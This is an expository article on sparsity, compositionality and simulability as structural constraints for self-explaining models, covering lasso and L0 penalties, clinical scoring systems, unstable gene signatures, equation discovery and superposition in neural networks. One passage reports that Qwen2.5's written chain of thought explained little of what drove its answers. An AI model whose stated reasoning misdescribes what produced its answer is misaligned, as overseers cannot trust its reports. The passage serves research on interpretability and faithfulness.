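# Sparsity, compositionality and simulability as structural constraints for self-explaining models

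## What a self-explaining model is, and what the three constraints are meant to do

A self-explaining model, also commonly called an "intrinsically interpretable model", is a machine-learning model whose structure serves as the explanation of its predictions. A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers so that the function's outputs match known answers in a dataset. In most large models nobody can say what the trained parameters mean, but in a self-explaining model they are arranged so that a reader can follow them.

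Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, reproduce a small self-explaining model made up of seven if-then statements, which other researchers fitted to the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The first statement gives a patient over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) a 58.9 per cent risk of stroke within a year. If it does not apply, the reader moves to the next, which gives a patient with a cerebrovascular disorder a 47.8 per cent risk, and so on down to a default of 8.7 per cent. The prediction uses nothing else, so a doctor who reads the list has read the whole model.

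A post hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method that is applied to a finished model and leaves it unchanged. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes several such methods. One fits a small linear model around a single prediction, and another computes a saliency map, which marks the pixels of an image that would most affect the output if changed. Lipton associates transparent models with the question "how does the model work?" and post hoc explanations with the question "what else can the model tell me?"

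Papers use different terms for self-explaining models. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms for "self-interpretable", while *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) uses "self-explanatory models". None of these terms means a model that writes out reasons for its answers. Lipton classifies written reasons as post hoc explanation, and gives the example of a game-playing system with a second model trained to put its strategy into words. The training rewarded the second model for matching explanations that human players had given, so its sentences could be plausible and still misdescribe how the first model chose its moves.

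### Two kinds of accuracy, and an audience

Murdoch and colleagues judge any interpretation by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the relationships in the data, which practitioners usually measure on unseen data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned; calling this "descriptive fidelity" distinguishes it from accuracy about the world. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about. They point out that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different account of the same model, and these accounts can all be consistent.

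A model can have high predictive accuracy and low descriptive fidelity, or the reverse. A seven-line rule list fitted to badly kept records is easy to describe without error, but it predicts poorly. A large neural network may predict very well even though every available description of it is partly wrong. Someone who wants to learn about strokes from a model needs both accurate predictions and an accurate description, because an error in either makes the conclusion unreliable.

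Interest in structural constraints rests on a claim by Murdoch and colleagues that limiting a model's form raises descriptive fidelity, because simple models are easier to describe correctly. Limiting the form also shrinks the set of models that training can choose from, which can lower predictive accuracy. However, they hold that sparsity may improve predictions when the true relationship is itself sparse, and whether accuracy must fall in general is disputed. Post hoc methods start from a trained model, so they can improve the description but leave predictive accuracy unchanged. Murdoch and colleagues advise constraining the model when the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and explaining it afterwards when only an intricate model will fit.

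### Training under a constraint

Ordinary training looks for the function with the smallest average error. Training a self-explaining model adds a condition on the function's structure:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to } f \text{ satisfying } C$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of candidate models, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and the correct answer for case $i$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from that answer. The part that matters most here is $C$. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) first take $C$ to be "$f$ is interpretable for $h$", where $h$ is the intended reader. They observe that the problem is unusable until someone turns this phrase into a condition that can be checked.

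Sparsity, compositionality and simulability are three ways to fill it in:

- Sparsity is a limit on how many inputs, parameters, connections or activations (the values that a network's units take for a given input) are non-zero.
- Compositionality is the property that meaningful parts of the computation can be interpreted independently.
- Simulability is the property that the intended reader can work through the model's whole decision process.

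The stroke list satisfies all three constraints, but models often satisfy only some of them. A linear model with ten thousand inputs is compositional, because each weight can be interpreted on its own, but it isn't simulable, because no person could add up the total. A neural network with very few connections is sparse, but it may still contain units that nobody can interpret. The constraints also differ in how they are checked. A program can measure sparsity by counting non-zero parameters. Simulability depends on the person as well as the model, since a statistician may be able to work through a decision tree that a patient can't. For compositionality, the wiring shows whether the parts are separate, but a person has to judge whether they are meaningful.

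There are two ways to impose a condition of this kind: put a price on violations during training, or choose a form of model in which violations cannot occur. One problem that Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, write out uses both. It produces a scoring system of the sort found in medicine, where each risk factor adds or subtracts a whole number of points:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{y_i\,\beta^{\top}x_i \le 0\} + \lambda_0\|\beta\|_0 + \lambda_1\|\beta\|_1, \qquad \beta \in \{L, \dots, U\}^P$$

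The sum over cases is the share of training examples that the score $\beta^{\top}x$ misclassifies. $\|\beta\|_0$ counts the inputs with non-zero points, and $\lambda_0$ is the penalty for each one, so an extra input is included only if it reduces error enough to offset that penalty. $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the points, and penalizing it discourages large ones. Every coefficient must be a whole number between $L$ and $U$, however much error an exception would remove.

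Whether a condition is encouraged by a penalty or built into the architecture matters most when it concerns the model's behaviour. In controlled experiments, Barbiero and colleagues found that properties encouraged by a penalty held only approximately, and only on data like the training data, whereas properties built into the architecture held for every input. A condition on the number of parameters avoids this problem because the number is fixed once training ends and anyone can verify it.

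### One set of ideas under several names

The two classifications that later authors cite most often divide the ground differently.

| Term used here | Murdoch and colleagues | Lipton |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Sparsity | No heading of its own; sparse linear models serve as an example of simulatability |
| Compositionality | Modularity | Decomposability |
| Simulability | Simulatability | Simulatability |
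| (none) | (none) | Algorithmic transparency |

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably converges to a unique solution. It does not limit the structure of the trained model, so it is not one of the structural constraints.

The definitions in the middle row differ in strictness. Murdoch and colleagues count a model as modular if a meaningful portion of its prediction-making can be interpreted independently. Lipton requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, which rules out a linear model whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. Few sizable models meet Lipton's definition, but a great many meet the one from Murdoch and colleagues to some degree.

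Authors also disagree about how the properties relate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Barbiero and colleagues place simulatability and decomposability under a single requirement, that the model combine its concepts only in ways the reader can reason about, and they deny that sparsity is a universal requirement. Lipton's terms are still used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, adopts them and enforces simulatability in code by capping the depth of its decision trees.

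### The fidelity argument

The case for building explanation into a model's structure is an argument about fidelity. Its best-known advocate is Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for any person to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. The steps of the argument are as follows.

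1. A post hoc explanation is a second object, distinct from the model it describes.
2. If that second object matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is worth having separately must therefore differ from the model somewhere.
3. The reader does not know where. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and any particular one may belong to that tenth.
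4. With a self-explaining model there is no second object. What the reader reads is what computes the prediction.
5. So nothing is lost between the model and its description.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without achieving the match that step 2 requires. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Such models typically use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data, but do not explicitly use race. A rule of the form "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce the predictions fairly well while naming a feature that the model does not use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses "behavioural faithfulness" to mean that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, and "explanatory faithfulness"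 to mean that their intermediate steps match as well.

Step 2 has another weakness, because an explanation can leave things out without being false, and "incomplete" is a milder criticism than Rudin's "wrong". How much a post hoc explanation loses is partly a question of measurement. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) converts explanations into predictors and measures how far they fall short of the original black box. The shortfall was small on the datasets tested, which is evidence against treating every post hoc explanation as badly lossy. However, this evidence concerns outputs, and therefore behavioural faithfulness. The paper also acknowledges that a method could score well but be useless to a practitioner if it spread its predictive content over forty features, and that, because the predictors are additive, the score does not reward an explanation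 for showing how inputs interact.

### Why an exact copy explains nothing

A more serious problem with steps 4 and 5 is that they are true of every model. A neural network is a chain of mathematical functions, and listing those functions with all their weights describes it without error. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that one could explain any prediction by giving the full chain as applied to that case, but the result would be of no use to a human. If perfect fidelity were enough to make a model self-explaining, every neural network would qualify, however large.

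Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this full record of a computation the "straightforward explanation" of a network. It scores well on accuracy, precision and falsifiability under the framework for judging explanations in their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). It fails on compression because it is no shorter than the weights it contains. It also fails on being hard to vary, because slightly changing a single weight usually hardly affects performance, so most of the detail in the record does not help explain the network.

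Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, also concluded from experience that compactness is, so far at least, a condition of understanding. They had a complete description of their networks, including every weight and elementary operation, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the processing worked. They did understand the training code, which fits on a few screens. They illustrate the point with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, despite a long tradition of instructional books.

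The fidelity argument survives the objection, but it now has to show that a structural constraint yields an exact description short enough for the reader to use, since any model already provides an exact one. This is also why the kind of model is a poor guide to whether it is interpretable. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since a sufficiently large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. If Lillicrap and Kording are right about Go, some tasks have no short solution that performs well, and a tight enough constraint must reduce predictive accuracy on those tasks.

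### What a description costs

Length alone is still too crude a measure. A compressed file is shorter than the original, but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, it is not obvious that reading it brings more understanding. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose a more careful criterion in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They set a minimum faithfulness, defined by the maximum error the reader will tolerate, and then look for the least complex explanation that meets it. The error limit applies to each part of the model as well as to the final output, so an explanation cannot pass by matching the output alone.

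They count complexity in bits and divide it up:

$$L(M, I) = \underbrace{L(D) + \sum_{f} L(f)}_{\text{describing the model}} \; + \; \underbrace{L^{\text{int}}}_{\text{interpreting its parts}}$$

$L(D)$ is the length needed to describe which part feeds which. $L(f)$ is the length needed to state what part $f$ computes, and a part that recurs in several places counts once. $L^{\text{int}}$ is the length needed to connect what the parts compute with concepts the reader already has. The total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation.

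Dividing a network into simpler parts makes the wiring between them more complex. A network treated as a single part has trivial wiring, but stating that part takes millions of numbers. Splitting the network into millions of tiny operations makes each part trivial, but leaves a wiring diagram that nobody could understand. A good decomposition lies somewhere between. The three constraints apply to different quantities in this accounting. Sparsity shortens the model's description by removing connections and parameters. Compositionality lets the reader interpret parts one at a time and then combine the results, which keeps $L^{\text{int}}$ from growing with every possible combination of parts. Simulability limits the entire sum for a given reader.

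The division also shows how a constraint can backfire. Gauderis and colleagues prove that simplifying a model's structure shortens the total only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the model as it adds in interpreting the parts. Suppose that a limit on connections forces a network to reuse its few remaining units for several jobs. The wiring takes fewer bits to describe, but the units become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, and each needs a long explanation. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) also warn that sparsity does not guarantee semantic clarity.

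How much the scheme can guide practice depends on $L^{\text{int}}$, which varies with the reader and is by far the harder quantity to measure. Gauderis and colleagues avoid using human judges by giving shorter codes to structures they expect people to find interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Their guarantee that compression helps holds only to the extent that this expectation is correct, and testing that expectation requires experiments with people.

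### Whether the readable parts do the work

A short, readable structure does not explain a prediction that comes from somewhere else. Gao and colleagues therefore define intrinsic interpretability causally. The interpretable components must lie on the path that produces the output, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The stroke list meets this requirement, since changing 58.9 to 20 changes what the model predicts for some patients. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's internal activations. It does not meet the requirement, because deleting it does not change any of the network's outputs.

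Some designs fall in between. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which a model's prediction must pass. To recover lost accuracy, some designers add a side channel that carries other information around this layer. Gao and colleagues still class such hybrids as intrinsic, with partial fidelity. Their test is lenient here, because changing a concept may shift the output a little even when the output depends mostly on the side channel.

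Barbiero and colleagues also require the converse, that no change elsewhere can alter the output while the concepts stay fixed. They score violations by comparing the directions in which a small change to the model's internal representation affects the output with those in which it affects the concepts. A score of 0 means the concepts account for all of the output's sensitivity to such changes, and 1 means they account for none.

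This measure gave violation scores consistently above 0.8 for Qwen2.5, a language model prompted to write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) alongside its answer. The written reasoning therefore accounted for little of what drove the answer. The measure covers only small changes around a given input, so it doesn't show whether replacing the reasoning wholesale would change the answer. The result is still a good reason not to treat written reasoning as a model's structure.

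Steerling-8B, a language model built around a layer of concepts, did far better. Barbiero and colleagues examined its roughly 33,000 human-supervised concepts and excluded from the computation about 101,000 others that the model had formed without supervision. When they kept only the 500 most active concepts, the violation fell below 0.1, but 500 is still more than a person can inspect for each predicted word. When they masked all but the top 16, the prediction depended on exactly those 16, but the model's predictive performance degraded.

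## Sparsity in models of tabular data: few inputs and few parameters

Restricting Steerling-8B to 16 concepts gave readers a list they could check, but made the model's predictions worse. Statisticians have long faced the same trade-off with tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a named measurement. Their standard model, the linear model, multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. An input whose coefficient is exactly zero adds nothing to the sum, so a linear model with few non-zero coefficients is short enough to read. A decision tree is also sparse if it has few leaves.

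### Two ways to charge for an input

The scoring-system problem in Marcinkevičs and Vogt combines an L0 penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients with an L1 penalty on the sum of their absolute values. Either penalty can also be used alone. Linear regression with only an L1 penalty is called the lasso.

Take a model that predicts a health score from age, blood pressure and pulse. Suppose that ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, gives them coefficients of 3.0, 0.8 and −0.3. Suppose also that the inputs are uncorrelated and standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the mean squared error is then a constant plus a separate term for each input, so the lasso minimises

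$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j (\beta_j - b_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $b_j$ is the unpenalised coefficient and $\beta_j$ is the new one. Moving a coefficient towards zero saves $\lambda$ per unit, and the error rises by the distance already moved. It therefore pays to keep shrinking the coefficient until that distance equals $\lambda$ or the coefficient reaches zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, every coefficient loses 0.5, and pulse, which started closer to zero than that, disappears.

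An L0 penalty is the same for any non-zero coefficient, so shrinking a coefficient part of the way does not reduce it. Each coefficient is either kept at $b_j$, which incurs the penalty, or set to zero, which adds $b_j^2/2$ to the error. Dropping age would add 4.5 to the error, dropping blood pressure 0.32 and dropping pulse 0.045. With a penalty of 0.1 per coefficient, only pulse is dropped.

| Input | No penalty | L1 penalty of 0.5 | L0 penalty of 0.1 |
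|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Blood pressure | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Pulse | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A reader can see exactly what the model computes from either column. The L0 column also preserves the estimated strength of each remaining association, such as the 3.0-point increase associated with a rise of one standard deviation in age. The lasso's coefficients understate these associations and distort the comparison between inputs. Age had 3.75 times the coefficient of blood pressure before the penalty and has more than eight times afterwards. Under both penalties, the zero for pulse means that pulse did not improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for a nonzero coefficient.

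The distortion grows as the list of inputs gets shorter. Removing blood pressure requires raising the L1 penalty to 0.8, which cuts the coefficient of age to 2.2. An L0 penalty of 0.4 would remove blood pressure and leave age at 3.0. For this reason, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* that the L1 penalty strongly biases very sparse models. One remedy is the relaxed lasso, which uses the lasso to choose the inputs and then moves their coefficients partly or fully back to an ordinary least-squares fit on those inputs alone. Full relaxation returns the coefficients in the example to 3.0, 0.8 and 0.

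### Searching for the best subset

Best-subset selection fixes the number of inputs in advance and looks for the set of that size with the smallest squared error:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \|y - X\beta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to } \|\beta\|_0 \le k$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs, $y$ holds the outcomes, and $k$ is the largest number of non-zero coefficients allowed. The search is hard because inputs can be useful in combination, so the best pair may not include the best single input. There are about 186 billion ways to choose 8 inputs from 100. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, reported that a commercial solver once finished this task in about three minutes but usually took an hour or longer on problems of this size. The lasso took less than a hundredth of a second to fit models at 100 penalty levels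 on data of the same size.

The lasso can predict better than best-subset selection, although many statisticians had regarded it as just a substitute that was easier to compute. Hastie and colleagues compared the two on data simulated from known coefficients, varying the signal-to-noise ratio. The lasso predicted better when noise was high, because shrinking the coefficients made them less sensitive to random variation in the sample, but worse when noise was low, because shrinkage then mostly added error. With 500 cases and 100 inputs, the two methods performed equally well at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.42, where even a perfect model could explain only 30 per cent of the variation in the outcome. They consider 20 per cent more typical of noisy observational data, so the lasso should often predict better in practice.

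The lasso models that predicted best kept many more inputs than the best-subset models, which makes them harder to read. A stronger penalty would have removed more inputs but shrunk the useful coefficients too far. The relaxed lasso matched or beat the other methods in nearly every simulation, and its models were as sparse as those from best-subset selection except at high noise. These results slightly understate how well best-subset selection performs, because the solver had only three minutes for each subset size and often could not confirm that it had found the best set.

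### Scoring systems

Even five coefficients are hard to use at a bedside if they have several decimal places, and the whole-number points of a scoring system avoid this. Rudin, Chen and colleagues reproduce a system that screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
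| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 |
| Female | −6 |

A patient screens positive with a total above 1. A reader can work out who screens positive without a computer. Any man with one of the listed risk factors does. A woman needs 8 points from the risk factors because being female subtracts 6, so she screens positive if she is at least 60 and has hypertension, or if she has one of those two risk factors and a body mass index of at least 40. A doctor who thinks this gap between men and women is too wide can point to the −6 as its cause.

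Fitting ordinary coefficients and rounding them is the obvious way to build such a system, but it can ruin the predictions. Rudin, Chen and colleagues give the example of a model with coefficients of 5.3 and 6.1 followed by many between 0.31 and 0.05. Rounding leaves only the 5 and the 6, and the small coefficients it sets to zero may together have carried much of the signal. Another approach is to search directly for the whole-number model that best balances error and length. RiskSLIM, a program that does this, produced a seizure score that intensive care units use to make treatment decisions. As of 2021, the best methods of this kind took up to an hour on data with thousands of cases and tens of inputs, which is slow for a doctor who wants to adjust the conditions and try again.

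### What a short list does for fidelity

Murdoch and colleagues claim that simple models are easier to describe correctly. This applies to sparse models because a reader can consider the size and direction of each of the few non-zero parameters. Their example comes from genomics, where a dataset may have thousands or millions of features. Researchers studying fruit flies and roundworms used sparse canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of features that vary together and sets most of the weights to zero. The remaining interactions fit into heatmaps small enough for a person to study, and biologists could use them to choose candidates for further experiments.

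Murdoch and colleagues present this mainly as a gain in relevancy, but fidelity should also improve. If thousands of features had non-zero weights, any readable figure would have to omit most of them, and so would misdescribe the model to some degree. A figure of a sparse model can show every weight. Mistakes in the data are also easier to catch when a model has few inputs. COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending, can require more than 130 inputs, and according to Rudin, Chen and colleagues, typing errors in those inputs have influenced decisions about people.

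### When sparsity helps prediction

Limiting the number of inputs improves predictions if most of them are irrelevant, because the model has fewer opportunities to fit noise. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) quotes a "sparsity principle" from the statistical literature, which says that an L1 penalty recovers the true signal well if it is sparse and badly if it is not. Approximate sparsity, where a few inputs matter a lot and the rest hardly at all, is often enough.

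Many datasets are not well described by a model with few inputs. Economic indicators tend to move together because they respond to the same underlying conditions, and *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) shows mathematically that the best linear forecast then spreads its weight thinly over many indicators. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri used a model that allowed either a few large coefficients or many small ones, and in five of their six applications the results did not favour a sparse model. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020), which recounts this analysis, questions how much the result depended on their prior assumptions.

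However, the lasso can predict well even where the sparsity principle implies it would fail. Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, studied data in which a few hidden factors drive both the outcome and thousands of measured inputs, as a biological pathway might affect both a disease and the activity of many genes. The best linear rule then gives weight to a large share of the inputs, but the lasso still predicts well because a few inputs are enough to reveal the state of the hidden factors. In simulations with 100 cases and three hidden factors, increasing the number of inputs to 10,000 made the lasso's predictions more accurate while its coefficients moved further from the correct ones.

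Whether a sparse model can handle weak signals therefore depends on where they come from. If thousands of inputs are noisy readings of three underlying quantities, dropping most of them barely reduces accuracy. Accuracy suffers more when each input contributes information of its own, and Bratsberg and colleagues do not expect the lasso to work well when there are very many hidden factors. Because a sparse model can predict well even when many inputs carry signal, its good predictions are poor evidence that the world is sparse.

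### Inputs that swap places

When two columns of a table are almost identical, such as two blood tests for the same substance, a model can give the first test a coefficient of 2 and the second a coefficient of 0, or the reverse, or give each a coefficient of 1. All three options produce nearly the same predictions and an L1 penalty of 2. An L0 penalty rules out the even split but does not favor either test. The choice between them then depends on chance variation in the data, and a slightly different sample of patients may reverse it. A reader who sees only the final model would conclude that only one of the tests matters.

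Bratsberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem on records of 289 breast tumours, using the activity of 4,948 genes to predict whether the cancer would spread to distant parts of the body within five years. They fitted a lasso model, which kept 26 genes on average, then deleted those genes and fitted another model to the rest. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The first model scored 0.654, and the second, which shared none of its genes, scored 0.675. Accuracy fell only when they repeated the deletion, to 0.593 and then 0.521. All these scores are low, but if the first 26 genes had been the ones that drive the disease, removing them should have noticeably reduced accuracy.

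Published gene signatures, short lists of genes used to predict the course of a disease, can also share few genes and still predict about equally well. Huang, Murphy and Xu (2018), in *Genes and functions from breast cancer signatures*, examined 33 breast cancer signatures because their minimal overlap had become a major concern. *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* describes a 17-gene signature that performs about as well as established tests but shares only one gene with the OncotypeDX test and none with Mammaprint. It concludes that the problem probably has many equivalent solutions. Researchers call a set of nearly equally accurate models of a given type a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

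Murdoch and colleagues therefore advise checking stability before interpreting any sparse set of parameters. If small changes to the data change which inputs remain in the model, nobody should interpret the coefficients. A simple check is to refit the model on many random subsets of the cases and count how often each input appears. The fruit-fly and roundworm study tested its model with different starting points and fitting settings, which is worthwhile, but when inputs are correlated, the model should also be tested on changed data.

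Applied strictly, the rule disqualifies many sparse models. Bratsberg and colleagues cite a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2011) that no method is both sparse and stable. The elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the L1 penalty, tends to keep correlated inputs together and is more stable. On the tumour data it reached an AUC of 0.693, but it kept 859 genes on average. An unstable model can still be useful for prediction, since its predictions may hardly change when the selected inputs do, and a test that measures 26 genes is cheaper than one that measures thousands. But instability undermines the inference that a gene matters in the disease because the model uses it.

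### What a zero coefficient means

An input that a sparse model leaves out may still be relevant in the world. Assuming otherwise is the most common misreading of these models. The examples so far show two reasons a relevant input can be left out. Pulse had some predictive value, but too little to outweigh the penalty for including it. The genes in the second tumour model were as informative as those in the first, but the first model left them out because its own genes made them redundant.

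A coefficient can also be zero because of how the analyst coded the data. Suppose that average income is the same in the north, south and east of a country and higher in the west, and that a regression compares each region with a baseline. If the baseline is the north, only the west needs a non-zero coefficient. If the baseline is the west, the other three regions all need one, so the model is no longer sparse even though its best predictions are the same.

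*The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) measures how much such choices matter in three published studies, each of which used a sparse method to decide which variables to control for when estimating a single effect. One study examined whether the deaths of semi-skilled white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The original specification gave an effect of 0.548 with a standard error of 0.167. Dropping different redundant columns moved the estimate between 0.242 and 0.657, whereas ordinary least squares gave 0.118 in every case. Kolesár and colleagues also devised two tests of the assumption that the true relationship is sparse, and these tended to reject it in all three studies. They recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of inputs approaches or exceeds the number of cases. That advice suits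 someone estimating one effect but doesn't help a reader who needs a model short enough to follow. Such a reader should at least know which baseline the analyst chose.

Non-zero coefficients also need to be interpreted with caution. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) examines equations that describe how several quantities change over time. If the real system is sparse enough, the data may not determine its equations uniquely, so even when a model fits perfectly, someone reading its weights can draw the wrong conclusions about which quantities influence which others.

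### Is a sparse model an interpretable one?

A model could pass every check described so far without helping its reader understand why the relationship holds. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers in equation discovery overlook this because they confuse sparsity with interpretability. Equation discovery uses data to find the formulas that govern a physical system. Its best-known method, SINDy, starts from a library of candidate terms and uses sparse regression to select the few that reproduce the system's behaviour. Rowan and Doostan classified sixteen earlier papers and found that all used sparsity as a mark of interpretability, but only two also considered what the terms meant physically.

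Their simplest example is a beam fixed at one end, with a force $F$ applied to the other. Suppose that sparse regression gives the displacement $u$ as

$$u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$$

An engineer can interpret this formula because of prior knowledge of beams. The engineer recognises the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the stiffening that occurs at large displacements, and knows that the formula fails for large forces, where it predicts that pushing harder bends the beam less. If $F$ were instead hours of study and $u$ a test result, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could say what the terms stand for, or whether the predicted decline after too much study is real.

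Rowan and Doostan then imagine a short equation for the spread of a substance through a fluid. Three of its terms describe familiar processes, but the fourth, $|\partial c/\partial x|\,c$, matches nothing known, so the equation is mysterious despite being short. They make the same point about Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which equation-discovery papers often cite as a model. The laws are compact, but Kepler did not know why they held, and about seventy years passed before Newton derived them from mechanics and gravitation. Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that a learned model is interpretable only if it follows from basic physical principles or serves as an empirical component of a model that does. They accept that, by this definition, the discovery of a new basic principle is never interpretable.

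The best reply to Rowan and Doostan is that their definition combines two separate achievements. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure with existing scientific knowledge. For example, physicists know the formula for the density of a dark matter halo and how each parameter changes its shape, but they can't explain why it has that shape. Kepler's laws were in the same position before Newton. In these terms, Rowan and Doostan show that sparsity does not make a model explainable, but they leave open whether it makes the model's structure easier to understand. Gambhir and colleagues add that some interpretation has to come first, because a scientist must identify a component of a model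 before relating it to anything known. Rowan and Doostan come close to agreeing. They grant that a sparse equation could still be interpreted later, since someone might eventually derive it, whereas there is little hope of deriving the formula inside a deep neural network.

Their definition is also too broad, because it includes opaque models. It counts a function for the energy stored in a deformed material as interpretable even if the function is a large neural network, because scientists know what its output represents. But they can know that without knowing how the network computes the output. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, defend sparse equations as simpler and more likely to generalise, but they too accept that a model confined to one well-defined physical quantity is explainable in its function, however complicated it is inside. That standard is reasonable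 for a component of a physical theory, but a self-explaining model's structure also has to show how it reaches its predictions.

The critique does show that counting terms measures only part of what a reader needs. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026) describes sparsity as a measure of "potential interpretability" and notes that two equivalent equations can receive different scores. For example, $(a+b)^2$ is one term, while $a^2 + 2ab + b^2$ is three. With tabular data, much of the meaning that a term count misses comes from the column names. A doctor can use the sleep apnea score because the doctor already knows what hypertension is, and the same five numbers would explain nothing if the columns were anonymous.

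Outside equation discovery, designers of sparse models have been more careful to distinguish sparsity from interpretability. Rudin, Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that model creators generally would not equate the two, and that nobody would find an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels. They also cited earlier work suggesting that people resist descriptions of complex matters that seem too simple. For loan decisions, they suggested building several small models, one for length of credit history and another for past defaults, and combining the results in a larger model. The larger model may have more parameters than the sparsest alternative, but a loan officer can examine it one part at a time.

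## Sparsity inside neural networks: few connections and few active units

A loan officer can examine a model built from smaller models because each part has a familiar subject, such as past defaults. The thousands of units between a neural network's input and output have no preassigned subjects, because training determines what each one does. Limiting the number of connections, or the number of units active at once, shortens the description of the network's structure. But this helps a reader only if someone can say what the remaining units mean, and many units in ordinary networks seem to have no single meaning.

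### Units that respond to unrelated things

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel. Each layer in turn reads from the channels and adds to them. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. Each unit in an MLP layer, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of the channels and, if the result activates it, adds a multiple of a fixed pattern to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

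Researchers first hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). A reader who knows that this neuron is active still can't tell which of the two is in the picture, and each of its outgoing weights applies to both.

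The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several units. Suppose a layer has two units and needs to represent three concepts. It can represent A by the activations (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows 120 degrees apart. A later layer can test for A by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in A's pattern and adding the results. The sum is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is, so a cut-off at zero separates the cases. If all three occur together, the patterns cancel and the later layer detects nothing. The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely coincide, but the first unit takes part in all three concepts and the second in two, so neither unit stands for a single concept.

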